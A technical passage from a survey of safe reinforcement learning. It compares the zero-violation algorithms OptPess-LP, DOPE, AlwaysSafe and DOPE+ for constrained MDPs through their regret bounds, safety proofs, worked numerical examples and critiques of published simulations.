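OPB's regret is of order $\sqrt{AK}/(\tau-c_0)$. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case than the larger of $\sqrt{AK}$ and $1/(\tau-c_0)^2$. This leaves open whether the term that grows with $K$ must depend on the safety margin $\tau-c_0$. In their simulations with four actions, OPB satisfied the constraint, and its regret rose as they moved the budget closer to the cost of the safe action.

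For problems with many steps, Liu and colleagues cite one earlier algorithm with no constraint violation, C-UCRL by Zheng and Ratliff. It requires known dynamics, and its regret grows with the three-quarter power of time. OptPess-LP also learns the dynamics, and its regret grows as $\sqrt K$.

### How OptPess-LP chooses a policy

The agent knows a baseline policy $\pi_0$ and its expected cost $c_0<\tau$. Before each episode, it updates its estimates and the common radius $\beta$ defined at the start, and computes

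$$c^+=\hat c+(1+HS)\,\beta,\qquad r^+=\hat r+\alpha_r\,\beta,\qquad \alpha_r=(1+HS)\Bigl(1+\frac{4H}{\tau-c_0}\Bigr).$$

Let $\tilde V_c(\pi)$ and $\tilde V_r(\pi)$ be the cost and reward that these numbers predict for a policy under the estimated dynamics $\hat P$. The agent then follows a simple rule:

- If $\tilde V_c(\pi_0)\ge(\tau+c_0)/2$, it plays the baseline.
- Otherwise, it plays the policy with the highest $\tilde V_r(\pi)$ among those with $\tilde V_c(\pi)\le\tau$.

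The agent finds that policy by solving the ordinary linear program over occupancy measures, with $\hat P$, $r^+$ and $c^+$ in place of the true values. The program has $SAH$ unknowns, as in OptCMDP-bonus, so pessimism adds no computation.

At the start, the agent plays the baseline policy even though its predicted cost is above budget. It can do this because it knows, independently of the data, that the baseline is safe.

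The rule uses the midpoint to leave room for exploration. If the agent left the baseline as soon as the baseline's predicted cost fell just below $\tau$, that cost would use up nearly the whole budget, and the agent could hardly deviate from the baseline. At the midpoint, at least half of the safety margin is still unused.

Suppose the running case of 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $\delta=0.01$ now has 20 million episodes and a safety margin of 3. An action with no visits has a radius of 5.7 and therefore a cost bonus of about 578. The free budget is half the margin, or 1.5, so the agent can plan to try that action in at most one episode in 385. This budget has to cover everything the agent tries, and a margin of 0.3 would allow only a tenth as much exploration.

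### Why it never exceeds the budget

The safety proof has to show that the predicted cost of a policy is never below its true cost. As in the analysis of OptCMDP, the value difference lemma splits the gap into errors at single steps, but it is more convenient here to average over simulated episodes, in which the agent moves according to $\hat P$:

$$\tilde V_c(\pi)-V_c(\pi)=\hat{\mathbb E}\Bigl[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl(c^+_h-c_h\bigr)(s_h,a_h)+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s'}\bigl(\hat P_h-P_h\bigr)(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\,V_{c,h+1}(s')\Bigr].$$

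In this version, the later costs $V_{c,h+1}(s')$ are true costs, so they lie between 0 and $H$. Predicted costs could be far larger because they contain bonuses.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate lies within its radius of the true value in every episode. The estimate $\hat c$ is then at most $\beta$ too low, so

$$c^+-c\;\ge\;(1+HS)\beta-\beta\;=\;HS\beta .$$

An error in the estimated dynamics can make the predicted cost too low. The probability of each of the $S$ next states may be off by up to $\beta$, and the expected future cost from each is at most $H$, so the sum over $s'$ is at least $-HS\beta$. The two contributions together are never negative, so $\tilde V_c(\pi)\ge V_c(\pi)$ for every policy. Any policy that the program admits has a predicted cost of at most $\tau$, so its true cost is also at most $\tau$. The remaining episodes use the baseline, which is safe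 by assumption.

The $HS$ in the bonus is there only to cover error in the estimated dynamics. Suppose a task has three states, ten steps and a budget of 2. A shortcut costs nothing itself, but with probability 0.3 it leads to a state where each of the nine remaining steps costs 1, for an expected cost of 2.7. The agent already knows those later costs well from other routes. It estimates the probability of reaching the bad state as 0.2, with a radius of 0.1. If it raised the shortcut's cost only by the radius, it would predict $0.2\times9+0.1=1.9$ and take the shortcut, going 0.7 over budget in expectation. Underestimating the probability by 0.1 lowers the predicted cost by 0.9, because the agent would incur the cost at each of nine steps. With the full bonus of 31 radii, the agent predicts 4.9 and avoids the shortcut.

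The factor is larger than necessary. Once the agent has tried an action, the errors in its estimated next-state probabilities sum to zero, so only half of the total absolute error can make it underestimate costs, and the same proof would work with $1+HS/2$.

### The best policy usually looks too expensive

In OptCMDP, the best safe policy $\pi^*$ was feasible in every planning problem, so the predicted reward of the agent's plan was never below $V_r(\pi^*)$. The regret proof relied on this guarantee, which OptPess-LP lacks. Its predicted costs are never too low, and the true cost of $\pi^*$ typically equals the budget $\tau$. The predicted cost of $\pi^*$ is therefore typically above $\tau$, which makes $\pi^*$ infeasible.

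The one-step example shows how the predicted reward can then fall short. Suppose the agent knows the safe action (reward 0.2, cost 0.1) but has to estimate both the reward and the cost of the risky one. Its estimates of 0.9 and 0.7 happen to be correct, with a radius of 0.2. As before, the pessimistic cost of 0.9 limits the risky action to a probability of 0.375 under the budget of 0.4. If it adds one radius to the reward as well, it predicts

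$$0.625\times0.2+0.375\times1.1=0.5375,$$

which is below the true optimum of 0.55.

Such a small shortfall can stop exploration permanently. Suppose there is a third action with a known reward of 0.54 and a known cost of 0.4. The best policy is still to toss a coin between the safe and risky actions, which earns 0.55. But the agent predicts only 0.5375 from mixing those two, so it takes the third action every time. It never tries the risky action again, so the radius stays at 0.2 and the prediction never changes. The agent loses 0.01 in every episode, and its regret grows in proportion to $K$.

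A larger reward bonus fixes this. With a bonus of $b$, the prediction is $0.4625+0.375\,b$, which reaches 0.55 at $b\approx0.233$. The agent then prefers the risky action, and both bonuses shrink together as data accumulate.

The risky action now has an estimated reward of 1.13, although no mean reward exceeds 1. If the agent capped its estimate at 1, as many algorithms do, the prediction would drop to 0.5 and the problem would return. The inflated reward makes up for the reward that the plan loses by overstating costs, and isn't meant as a believable estimate.

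The size of the bonus has a simple explanation. The best policy earns 0.35 more than the safe action and uses the whole margin of 0.3 to do so, which makes about 1.17 units of reward per unit of budget. Overstating the cost by one unit takes away one unit of budget, so the reward must go up by 1.17 units to compensate. In general, with correct estimates, the bonus has to be at least

$$\frac{V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\pi_0)}{\tau-c_0}\times(\text{the cost bonus}).$$

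The agent doesn't know $V_r(\pi^*)$, so the algorithms assume the largest possible gain, which is 1 in a bandit and $H$ in an episode of $H$ steps. This assumption produces the factor $H/(\tau-c_0)$. The bonus must also cover errors in the estimates. If the cost estimate is a full radius too high and the reward estimate a full radius too low, the example needs a bonus of 0.667 instead of 0.233. OPB's formula gives 1.53 because it also allows for the largest possible gain. The formal lemma in the main text of Pacchiano and colleagues omits part of the allowance for estimation error, but its proof and their regret theorem include it.

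### Mixing the best policy with the baseline

Liu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a proof for whole episodes. They consider an agent that picks one policy at the start of the episode and follows it throughout, choosing $\pi^*$ with probability $\gamma$ and the baseline otherwise. Here $\gamma$ is the largest probability at which the upper bound on the mixture's expected cost stays within the limit.

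Nobody can compute the mixture, since $\pi^*$ is unknown, but the proof only requires it to exist as a candidate in the agent's program. To follow the mixture, the agent must remember the result of the coin flip for the whole episode, whereas the program covers only policies that choose actions from the current state and step. However, a weighted average of two occupancy measures satisfies the same linear constraints as the originals, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy of this kind, with the same predicted reward and cost as the mixture.

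Now let $e=\tilde V_c(\pi^*)-V_c(\pi^*)$ be the amount by which the plan overstates the cost of $\pi^*$. The predicted cost of $\pi^*$ is then at most $\tau+e$, and that of the baseline is below $(\tau+c_0)/2$, since otherwise the agent would be playing the baseline. If $\pi^*$ looks too expensive, the mixture uses exactly the whole budget, so

$$\tau\;\le\;\gamma(\tau+e)+(1-\gamma)\frac{\tau+c_0}{2},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\tau-c_0}{\tau-c_0+2e}.$$

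As the margin grows relative to the error, the mixture goes from nearly all baseline to nearly all $\pi^*$.

The rest of the argument compares what the mixture loses with what the reward bonus adds. Let $B$ be the expected sum of the radii that $\pi^*$ meets in a simulated episode. The errors in cost and dynamics add up to at most $e\le2(1+HS)B$. The bonus makes the predicted reward of $\pi^*$ exceed its true reward by at least $(\alpha_r-1-HS)B$. The agent's plan is at least as good on paper as the mixture, so $\tilde V_r(\pi_k)\ge\gamma\,\tilde V_r(\pi^*)$. For this to be at least $V_r(\pi^*)$, it is enough that

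$$(\tau-c_0)\,(\alpha_r-1-HS)\,B\;\ge\;4(1+HS)\,B\,H .$$

$B$ cancels because it appears on both sides, so the condition is the same early and late in learning. Solving for $\alpha_r$ gives the multiplier that OptPess-LP uses. The 4 is the product of two factors of 2. One allows for a cost estimate that is already too high before the agent adds the bonus, and the other allows for a baseline that may seem to use up half the margin.

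The multipliers are large even for a small problem. With 10 states, 10 steps and a margin of 3, the agent adds 101 confidence radii to each cost and about 1,450 to each reward. With a margin of 0.3, it adds more than 13,000 to each reward.

### Regret and the number of baseline episodes

The regret splits into three parts:

$$\text{regret}=\underbrace{\sum_{\text{baseline}}\bigl(V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\pi_0)\bigr)}_{\text{waiting}}+\underbrace{\sum_{\text{other}}\bigl(V_r(\pi^*)-\tilde V_r(\pi_k)\bigr)}_{\text{at most zero}}+\underbrace{\sum_{\text{other}}\bigl(\tilde V_r(\pi_k)-V_r(\pi_k)\bigr)}_{\text{prediction error}},$$

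where "baseline" stands for the episodes in which the rule forces the agent to play $\pi_0$. The middle part is at most zero thanks to the enlarged bonus.

The waiting is limited because the agent learns about the baseline while playing it. In each of these episodes the baseline's predicted cost is at least $(\tau+c_0)/2$ and its true cost is $c_0$, so the prediction is off by at least half of the margin. But prediction errors shrink with the number of visits, and over $K_0$ baseline episodes they add up to the order of $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK_0}+H^4S^3A$ at most. Therefore

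$$\frac{\tau-c_0}{2}\,K_0\;\le\;\tilde O\bigl(H^2\sqrt{S^3AK_0}+H^4S^3A\bigr).$$

The left side grows faster than the right, so $K_0$ can't be arbitrarily large. Solving for it gives

$$K_0\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^4S^3A}{\min\{(\tau-c_0)^2,\ \tau-c_0\}}\right),$$

and each of these episodes loses at most $H$.

For the prediction error, the visit-count argument from OptCMDP applies again with a larger bonus. The reward error at a single step is now up to $1+\alpha_r$ radii, and $\alpha_r$ is of the order of $H^2S/(\tau-c_0)$ for all but very large margins. The sum of the radii grows as $H\sqrt{SAK}$. Multiplying these gives the leading term of the regret bound,

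$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK}\;+\;\frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{(\tau-c_0)^2,\ \tau-c_0\}}\right).$$

OptPess-LP eliminates the violation, and its regret still grows as $\sqrt K$. The leading term of its regret bound is larger than the corrected bound for OptCMDP, $H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$, by a factor of $H\sqrt S/(\tau-c_0)$. Liu and colleagues give this factor as $H/(\tau-c_0)$ because their table overstates OptCMDP's regret by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

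The one-step example shows that pessimism doesn't reduce the effect of uncertainty, but makes the agent lose reward instead of exceeding the cost limit. Suppose again that the agent has to learn only the cost of the risky action, that its estimates are exact, and that it uses the same radius as the OptCMDP agent did. In each episode, the OptPess-LP agent loses 1.17 units of reward for every unit of expected radius, whereas the OptCMDP agent exceeded the limit by one unit of cost. The OptPess-LP agent's regret is about 840 after 10,000 episodes and 1,860 after 40,000, while the OptCMDP agent's hard violation was about 820 and 1,710.

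In larger problems, the agent spends most of the episodes waiting to leave the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the easiest possible one, which always passes through the same ten states, and the agent has estimated its costs exactly. Its predicted cost is still too high by ten bonuses of 101 radii each. In the running case with 20 million episodes and a margin of 3, that excess falls below half of the margin only after about 15 million episodes. With the original 10,000 episodes, the agent would never leave the baseline, whatever the margin. Even without constants and logarithms, the regret bound takes nearly 30 million episodes to fall below $HK$, the regret of an agent that earns nothing.

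Liu and colleagues report no experiments, but the experiments in *DOPE* show the same slow start. Most of the delay comes from the crude factor $HS$ in the cost bonus rather than from pessimism itself. OPB, which has no dynamics to learn, needs a cost bonus of only one radius.

### When the baseline's cost is unknown or wrong

OptPess-LP takes as input the exact cost of the baseline, which few people would know. The proof also works with any number $c_0'$ between the baseline's true cost and the budget, but this shrinks the margin in the regret bound and so weakens the bound.

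If no such number is available, Liu and colleagues suggest playing the baseline and averaging its cost until the average is at least three confidence radii below the budget. They then set $c_0'$ to the average plus one radius. This keeps at least half of the true margin, so the leading term of the regret bound at most doubles.

However, the radius they use for this average is too small. They take $\sqrt{\log(2K/\delta)/(kH)}$ after $k$ episodes, as if a longer episode made the average total cost more precise. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, the total of an episode can be anything from 0 to $H$, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

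$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2k}} .$$

With 10 steps, 10,000 planned episodes and $\delta=0.01$, the paper's radius after 1,000 baseline episodes is 0.04, but the correct radius is 0.85. If a baseline has a cost of 10 in a fifth of its episodes and zero in the others, its average cost over 1,000 episodes is typically off by about 0.13. That is three times the radius that is supposed to bound this error almost certainly.

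The correction is easy and does little harm. The agent needs about $8H^2\log(2K/\delta)/(\tau-c_0)^2$ episodes for the estimate instead of $16\log(2K/\delta)/(H(\tau-c_0)^2)$. With ten steps per episode, this is 500 times as many, but it is still small compared with the bound on the number of episodes the agent spends on the baseline anyway. The issue doesn't arise in bandits, because an episode has only one step. Pacchiano and colleagues use a similar opening phase for bandits, and *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) extends it to a safe action whose reward is also unknown.

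A wrong value of $c_0$ can't by itself cause a violation. OptPess-LP uses $c_0$ only in the rule for leaving the baseline and in the reward bonus, and the safety proof depends on neither. If the stated cost is too high, the reward bonus is larger than necessary, and if it is too low, the agent stays with the baseline longer, possibly forever. Suppose the budget is 5, the baseline truly costs 4 and the designer enters 3. The agent leaves once the baseline's predicted cost is below 4, but a pessimistic prediction never falls below the true cost, so the agent never leaves.

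The dangerous mistake is to supply a baseline that isn't safe. If the baseline costs 6 against a budget of 5, its predicted cost stays above 6, and the agent plays it in every episode, with a hard violation of 1 each time. With enough data, a lower bound on the baseline's cost would eventually rise above the budget and reveal the error, but OptPess-LP doesn't compute one.

OptPess-LP can't use a baseline that costs exactly the budget, even though that baseline is safe. The margin is zero, the reward bonus is infinite, and the predicted cost never drops below the threshold of $\tau$. This difficulty comes partly from the problem itself. If the only known safe action uses the whole budget, giving any probability to an untried action might exceed the budget. The lower bound for bandits, $1/(\tau-c_0)^2$, grows without limit as $c_0$ approaches $\tau$ for the same reason.

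With some baselines of this kind, an agent could still start exploring. For example, a baseline that mixes a low-cost action with a high-cost one may have a cost exactly equal to the budget. By running it, the agent would soon learn that the low-cost action alone stays well under the budget, and it could then adopt that action as its new baseline and explore from there. OptPess-LP does not do this because its rule tests only the baseline it was given.

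Without a baseline policy, zero violation cannot be guaranteed. The second algorithm of Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs only the cost of some safe policy, not the policy itself, but it exceeds the budget in early episodes. Its pessimistic term comes from a bandit algorithm that Xin Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*.

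## DOPE, which is also optimistic about the dynamics

OptPess-LP never exceeds the budget, but it can run its baseline for millions of episodes before it learns anything new. Archana Bura and colleagues at Texas A&M University set out to shorten that wait in *DOPE* ("doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration"), which combines two earlier algorithms. It plans with high costs and even higher rewards, as OptPess-LP does, and lets the planner pick the most favourable dynamics that the data allow, as in OptCMDP.

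Optimism about the dynamics lets the planner choose dynamics under which accidents are rare, so it can underestimate a policy's cost. DOPE still stays within its cost limit because its cost penalty is large enough to offset this underestimate.

### How DOPE plans

DOPE uses nearly the same ranges as OptCMDP. The radius for a mean reward or cost after $n$ visits is $\beta=\sqrt{L'/n}$ with $L'=2\ln(6\,SAHK/\delta)$. The radius $\beta^P$ for a transition probability has OptCMDP's formula, with $L=\ln(2\,SAHK/\delta)$ as its logarithm. Let $\bar\beta^P$ be the sum of $\beta^P$ over all next states. With rewards maximised, the planner works with

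$$c^+=\hat c+\beta+H\bar\beta^P,\qquad r^+=\hat r+\frac{3H}{\tau-c_0}\,\beta+\frac{H^2}{\tau-c_0}\,\bar\beta^P .$$

Write $V(\pi;P')$ for the expected total of an episode when the dynamics are $P'$. After an opening phase of $K_0$ episodes on the baseline, the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi,\,P'}\;V_{r^+}(\pi;P')\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c^+}(\pi;P')\le\tau,\quad P'\text{ plausible},$$

and plays the resulting policy $\pi_k$. This is OptCMDP's extended linear program with raised costs in place of lowered ones, so it has $S^2AH$ unknowns.

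DOPE's reward bonus makes up for the overstated costs, as in OptPess-LP. The bonus can be smaller in DOPE because the planner's candidates include the true dynamics and DOPE has no midpoint rule. The mixing argument then works with a factor of $H/(\tau-c_0)$, instead of the $4H/(\tau-c_0)$ required for OptPess-LP.

### Why favourable dynamics don't break the budget

Let $P_k$ be the dynamics the planner chose and $P$ the true dynamics. As in the safety proof for OptPess-LP, the value difference lemma splits the amount by which $P_k$ understates the cost of $\pi_k$ into per-step errors. Each error is the difference between the two sets of next-state probabilities, weighted by true later costs of at most $H$.

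With high probability, $P$ and $P_k$ both lie within $\beta^P$ of the estimate, so they differ by at most $2\beta^P$ for each next state. Both also sum to one, so only half of the total difference of up to $2\bar\beta^P$ can make a plan look too cheap. It can hide at most $H\bar\beta^P$ of the cost at each step, which is exactly the last term of $c^+$. The term $\beta$ covers the error in the cost estimate itself. Therefore

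$$V_c(\pi_k;P)\;\le\;V_{c^+}(\pi_k;P_k)\;\le\;\tau .$$

The published proof allows for a gap of only one radius between the two models, and later work found a flaw in the bonus. The bonus is still large enough to keep the policy within the budget, because the probabilities sum to one.

The penalty keeps the agent off the shortcut from the last section, which has a 0.3 chance of nine costly steps. The agent again estimates that chance as 0.2, with a radius of 0.1 for each of three next states. The planner may now use 0.1, which gives a predicted cost of only 0.9. But the penalty on the shortcut is $0.1+10\times0.3=3.1$, which raises the plan's cost to 4.0. That is above the true cost of 2.7 and well above the budget of 2.

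### Where the factor of root S comes from

The leading term of DOPE's regret bound is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\,S\sqrt{AK}\right),$$

which is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

The difference comes from how each algorithm's uncertainty about the next state adds up. OptPess-LP gives every next state the same radius $\sqrt{Z/n}$, even those the agent has never reached, so the total is $S\sqrt{Z/n}$. DOPE's radius depends on the estimated probability and is roughly $2\sqrt{\hat P L/n}$, so the total over $S$ states is at most about $2\sqrt{SL/n}$, as in the analysis of OptCMDP. The visit-count argument contributes another factor of $\sqrt S$ in both cases, giving a factor of $S$ for DOPE and $S^{3/2}$ for OptPess-LP.

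The opening phase is also shorter. If DOPE plays the baseline for $K_0$ episodes while it has no feasible plan, the same reasoning as for OptPess-LP gives $K_0(\tau-c_0)\le\tilde O(S\sqrt{AH^4K_0})$. So $K_0$ is at most of order $S^2AH^4/(\tau-c_0)^2$, which has one fewer factor of $S$ than the bound for OptPess-LP.

The proof doesn't really support Bura and colleagues' claim that these gains come from being optimistic about both the rewards and the dynamics. The step that saves $\sqrt S$ uses only the width of the ranges, and OptCMDP-bonus, which has the same ranges but plans with the estimated dynamics, also has $S$ in its leading term. OptPess-LP would probably gain as much from narrower ranges alone.

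### AlwaysSafe, which starts from a known safety model

*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) achieves zero violation by giving the agent a small model of everything that matters for safety instead of a baseline policy. For example, someone who deploys a mobile robot can mark the stairs on its map without knowing where its deliveries will go.

The method describes a state by several variables, such as position and destination, and drops those that don't affect costs, either directly or through other variables. Two states that match on the remaining variables count as one abstract state. This is valid if every action has the same cost in both states and leads to the same distribution over next abstract states. The agent knows the costs and dynamics of this abstract model and must learn only the rest.

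Planning adds a second set of occupancies to the linear program, with one occupancy for each pair of abstract state and action. They must equal the sums of the ordinary occupancies, follow the known abstract dynamics and stay within the budget. These constraints still don't guarantee safety, as one of the paper's examples shows once numbers are added. An episode leads to state X with probability $p$ and otherwise to state Y. In X, action $a$ earns 1 and costs 1, while $b$ earns and costs nothing. In Y, $b$ earns 1 and costs nothing, while $a$ earns nothing and costs 1. The abstract model merges X and Y because each action costs the same in both.

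Let $p$ be 0.5 and the budget 0.2. A policy that treats X and Y alike is certain to be safe if it plays $a$ with probability at most 0.2, but it earns only 0.5. The best policy plays $b$ in Y and plays $a$ in X with probability 0.4, for a value of 0.7. Suppose the agent knows only that $p$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75. An optimistic planner assumes $p = 0.25$, because Y is better than X, and plays $a$ in X with probability 0.8. It calculates a cost of 0.2, but the true cost is 0.4.

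AlwaysSafe starts with a policy defined on abstract states, which is safe but may perform poorly. As it learns, it moves to a policy defined on full states, which can be optimal but has no safety guarantee. Simão and colleagues prove that AlwaysSafe never violates the constraint and report that it eventually reaches optimal performance in their tests, but they give no regret bound. Bura and colleagues object to how those tests measure success, because the average reward of an episode can look close to optimal while regret still grows in proportion to $K$.

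### The simulations

Bura and colleagues ran what they describe as the first implementations of OptCMDP and OptPess-LP. They used every algorithm's radii as published, without scaling, and averaged results over 20 random runs per task. According to the main text, the baseline is the best policy for a budget set at 20% of the real budget.

The smallest task in the DOPE paper has three states in a circle. At each step, the agent can move to the next state, which has no reward or cost, or stay, which gives a reward equal to the state's number and costs 1. An episode has six steps and a cost budget of 3. The best policy goes to state 3 and stays there for three steps, for a total reward of 9. The paper calls the reward an objective cost, but minimising it would make the task trivial, since an agent that always moves would incur no cost of either kind.

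Costs here depend only on the action, so AlwaysSafe's abstract model has a single state and the agent knows the whole cost function from the start. AlwaysSafe still did worse than DOPE. Neither of its two variants reached $\sqrt K$ regret in the episodes simulated, and the appendix describes their regret as linear.

| Algorithm | Needed in advance | Leading term of regret bound | Regret in the three-state task | Hard violation |
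|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | nothing | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | low | large |
| AlwaysSafe | safety model | none | linear | zero |
| OptPess-LP | baseline and its cost | $H^3S^{3/2}\sqrt{AK}/(\tau-c_0)$ | linear for a long time | zero |
| DOPE | baseline and its cost | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/(\tau-c_0)$ | linear at first, then $\sqrt K$ | zero |

The second task is media streaming. A wireless station fills a device's buffer, which holds up to 20 packets, while the device plays packets at random times. At each of ten steps, the station chooses either a fast service that delivers a packet with probability 0.9 or a slow one that does so with probability 0.1. The station tries to keep the buffer from being empty, and may use the fast service at most five times per episode on average. AlwaysSafe does not apply to this task. OptCMDP learned fastest but significantly exceeded the limit on fast service. DOPE's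 regret grew linearly at first and then as the square root of the number of episodes, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly when DOPE's slowed. Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the constraint.

An appendix adds a shop with room for six items that orders stock over seven days, and the ranking is the same. The demand probabilities printed there add up to 0.8 instead of 1, so the published code is a better starting point for repeating this test. In all three tasks, a baseline closer to the budget lowered DOPE's regret slightly.

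### Counting the baseline episodes

Bura and colleagues attribute OptPess-LP's poor results to how long it runs the baseline. We can estimate this time for the three-state task from the published formulas. We use $K=10^6$, $\delta=0.05$ and a baseline cost of 0.6, which is 20% of the budget and leaves a margin of 2.4. Costs and moves are not random here, so the agent's estimates are exact after one visit. We also assume that the baseline visits a single state-action pair at each step, so each of these six pairs has $n$ visits after $n$ episodes.

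For OptPess-LP, the logarithm in the radius is $Z=\ln(16\times9\times2\times6\times10^6/0.05)\approx24.27$. Liu and colleagues add $1+HS=19$ radii to the cost of each step, which makes 114 radii per episode. The agent leaves the baseline when its predicted cost falls below the midpoint of 1.8:

$$0.6+114\sqrt{\frac{24.27}{n}}<1.8,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n>24.27\times\Bigl(\frac{114}{1.2}\Bigr)^2\approx219{,}000 .$$

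For DOPE, $L'\approx44.4$ and $L\approx21.1$. Since every move is certain, $\hat P(1-\hat P)$ is zero, and only the second part of $\beta^P$ remains. It is $14L/(3n)\approx98.4/n$ for each of the three next states. The baseline is a feasible plan once

$$6\sqrt{\frac{44.4}{n}}+6\times6\times3\times\frac{98.4}{n}\le2.4,\qquad\text{which holds from}\qquad n\approx5{,}700 .$$

The baseline earns at most 1.8 per episode, while the best policy earns 9. Over the opening phase alone, OptPess-LP therefore loses about 1.6 million units of reward relative to the best policy, and DOPE loses about 41,000.

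Other reasonable assumptions change these numbers only moderately. Bura and colleagues' own condition counts the cost radius twice, in case the cost estimate is already too high, and is met after about 7,300 episodes. Their safety guarantee holds with probability $1-5\delta$, so DOPE's $\delta$ should be 0.01 for a fair comparison, which gives 6,100 episodes. The appendix, unlike the main text, puts the baseline for this task at 10% of the budget. With that baseline, the waits are about 173,000 and 5,000 episodes.

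Every deterministic policy in this task costs a whole number, so a baseline that costs exactly 0.6 must sometimes randomize. This spreads its visits over more pairs, which also lengthens both waits. If the baseline starts in state 1, moves at every step before the last, and stays with probability 0.6 at the last step, OptPess-LP needs about 250,000 episodes and DOPE about 6,600.

The midpoint rule accounts for a factor of four in the gap, since OptPess-LP would leave after 55,000 episodes if it could use the full margin. The remaining factor of almost ten comes from the radii. OptPess-LP's radius is as wide for a move that has had the same outcome thousands of times as for one with random outcomes, while DOPE's radius for the former shrinks as $1/n$. The free choice of dynamics does not affect this calculation, because the estimated dynamics are already correct.

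Deterministic moves also exaggerate DOPE's advantage. If every action led to each of the three states with equal probability, a baseline with one action per state would need about 570,000 episodes under OptPess-LP's rule and 140,000 under DOPE's condition. The ratio drops from 38 to four, which is about what the midpoint rule alone would produce.

DOPE is more pessimistic than OptPess-LP about actions with few visits. In the three-state task, DOPE adds about 1,780 to the cost of an untried action, while OptPess-LP adds 94, and DOPE's penalty stays larger for roughly the first 400 visits. The proof would work with a far smaller penalty, because an error about the next state can add at most $H=6$ to the cost. Capping the part of the penalty that covers this error at 6 would be just as safe.

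In the media streaming problem, which has 21 states, OptPess-LP adds 211 radii at each of ten steps. Even under the same favourable assumptions, the baseline phase lasts about 32 million episodes, so in a run of a million episodes the agent would use only the baseline policy.

### What tests on tasks this small can show

The simulations show that the constants in these algorithms matter. In theory, DOPE improves on OptPess-LP by a factor of $\sqrt S$, which is only 1.7 in the three-state task, yet its wait is nearly forty times as short. Because the constants can have such a large effect, the simulations do not test the factor of $\sqrt S$. Testing it would require varying the number of states while keeping everything else fixed.

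They also don't isolate the effect of optimism about the dynamics, because Bura and colleagues changed the radii, the switching rule and the planner together. Running OptPess-LP with DOPE's radii, or DOPE with the estimated dynamics, would have separated these effects. The calculation above suggests that most of the early advantage would remain without the free choice of dynamics.

Twenty runs without a violation are weak evidence of safety, so the case for DOPE's safety depends on the proof. An algorithm that failed in 14% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a violation.

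The regret bound is not very informative at this scale. Its proof ends with a constant term of $S^4H^9A/(\tau-c_0)^2$, which the theorem's statement omits. In the three-state task this term is about 280 million, whereas an agent can't lose more than 6 million in a million episodes if rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Part of the term's size comes from an error in the proof, which moves a factor out of a square root without taking its root. Correcting this reduces the term to the order of $S^3H^6A/(\tau-c_0)$, or about a million. The theorem also gives $K_0$ only up to constants and logarithms, but the agent needs an actual number.

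Bura and colleagues obtained the baseline policy by solving the true task with a smaller budget, which requires knowledge that a learning agent lacks. A hand-made baseline would usually earn less reward for the same cost.

The extended program is also hard to scale, since it already has 8,820 unknowns for media streaming and that number grows with the square of the number of states. Bura and colleagues leave larger tasks to future work, but they also argue for adopting the approach in real-world use, which three toy problems are not enough to justify. They are more careful in their ethics statement, where they warn that the guarantee covers expected cost and not single episodes, so a power system under such a controller could occasionally enter a state bad enough to trip its breakers.

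## DOPE+ and the distance to the best possible regret

DOPE's regret bound leaves a lot of room for improvement. No algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning can guarantee regret below the order of $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$. This limit also applies to CMDPs, because an ordinary task is a CMDP in which every action has zero cost. With 10 states, 10 steps and a margin of 3, DOPE's bound is 33 times this limit.

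*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces DOPE+, an algorithm that cuts this factor to about 10. DOPE+ starts with the baseline, then solves DOPE's program with a different penalty for uncertain dynamics.

### An episode has only so much variance

By the value difference lemma, an agent that plans with dynamics $P_k$ instead of the true dynamics $P$ misjudges the cost of an episode by

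$$V_c(\pi;P)-V_c(\pi;P_k)=\mathbb E_k\Bigl[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s'}(P-P_k)(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\,V_{c,h+1}(s')\Bigr],$$

where $\mathbb E_k$ averages over episodes simulated with $P_k$. DOPE's proof replaces every later cost $V_{c,h+1}(s')$ by its maximum, $H$, which gives an error of the order of $H^2\sqrt{S/n}$ over $H$ steps.

This is wasteful if the later cost is nearly the same in every next state, because a wrong guess about the next state then does no harm. Both $P$ and $P_k$ sum to one, so subtracting a constant from all the later costs leaves the error unchanged. Yu and colleagues subtract $\mu$, the mean later cost under $P_k$. The two sets of probabilities differ by at most about $4\sqrt{P_kL/n}$ for each next state, with $L=\ln(SAHK/\delta)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

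$$\sum_{s'}4\sqrt{\frac{P_k(s')\,L}{n}}\;\bigl|V_{c,h+1}(s')-\mu\bigr|\;\le\;4\sqrt{\frac{SL}{n}}\;\sigma_h,\qquad \sigma_h^2=\sum_{s'}P_k(s')\bigl(V_{c,h+1}(s')-\mu\bigr)^2 .$$

So the factor $H$ has become $\sigma_h$, the standard deviation of the later cost over the next state. (Strictly, $\sigma_h$ has to use later costs under $P_k$ instead of $P$. The swap adds a product of two errors, which shrinks as $1/n$.)

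At a single step, $\sigma_h$ can still be of the order of $H$. The saving comes from the fact that it can't be that large at every step. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and a fair coin flipped after the first step decides whether the other nine all cost 1 or all cost 0. Their total cost is 0 or 9, so its variance is 20.25, but nothing is uncertain after the flip, so all later variances are zero. If a separate fair coin decides each of the nine costs instead, each flip has a variance of 0.25, for a total of 2.25.

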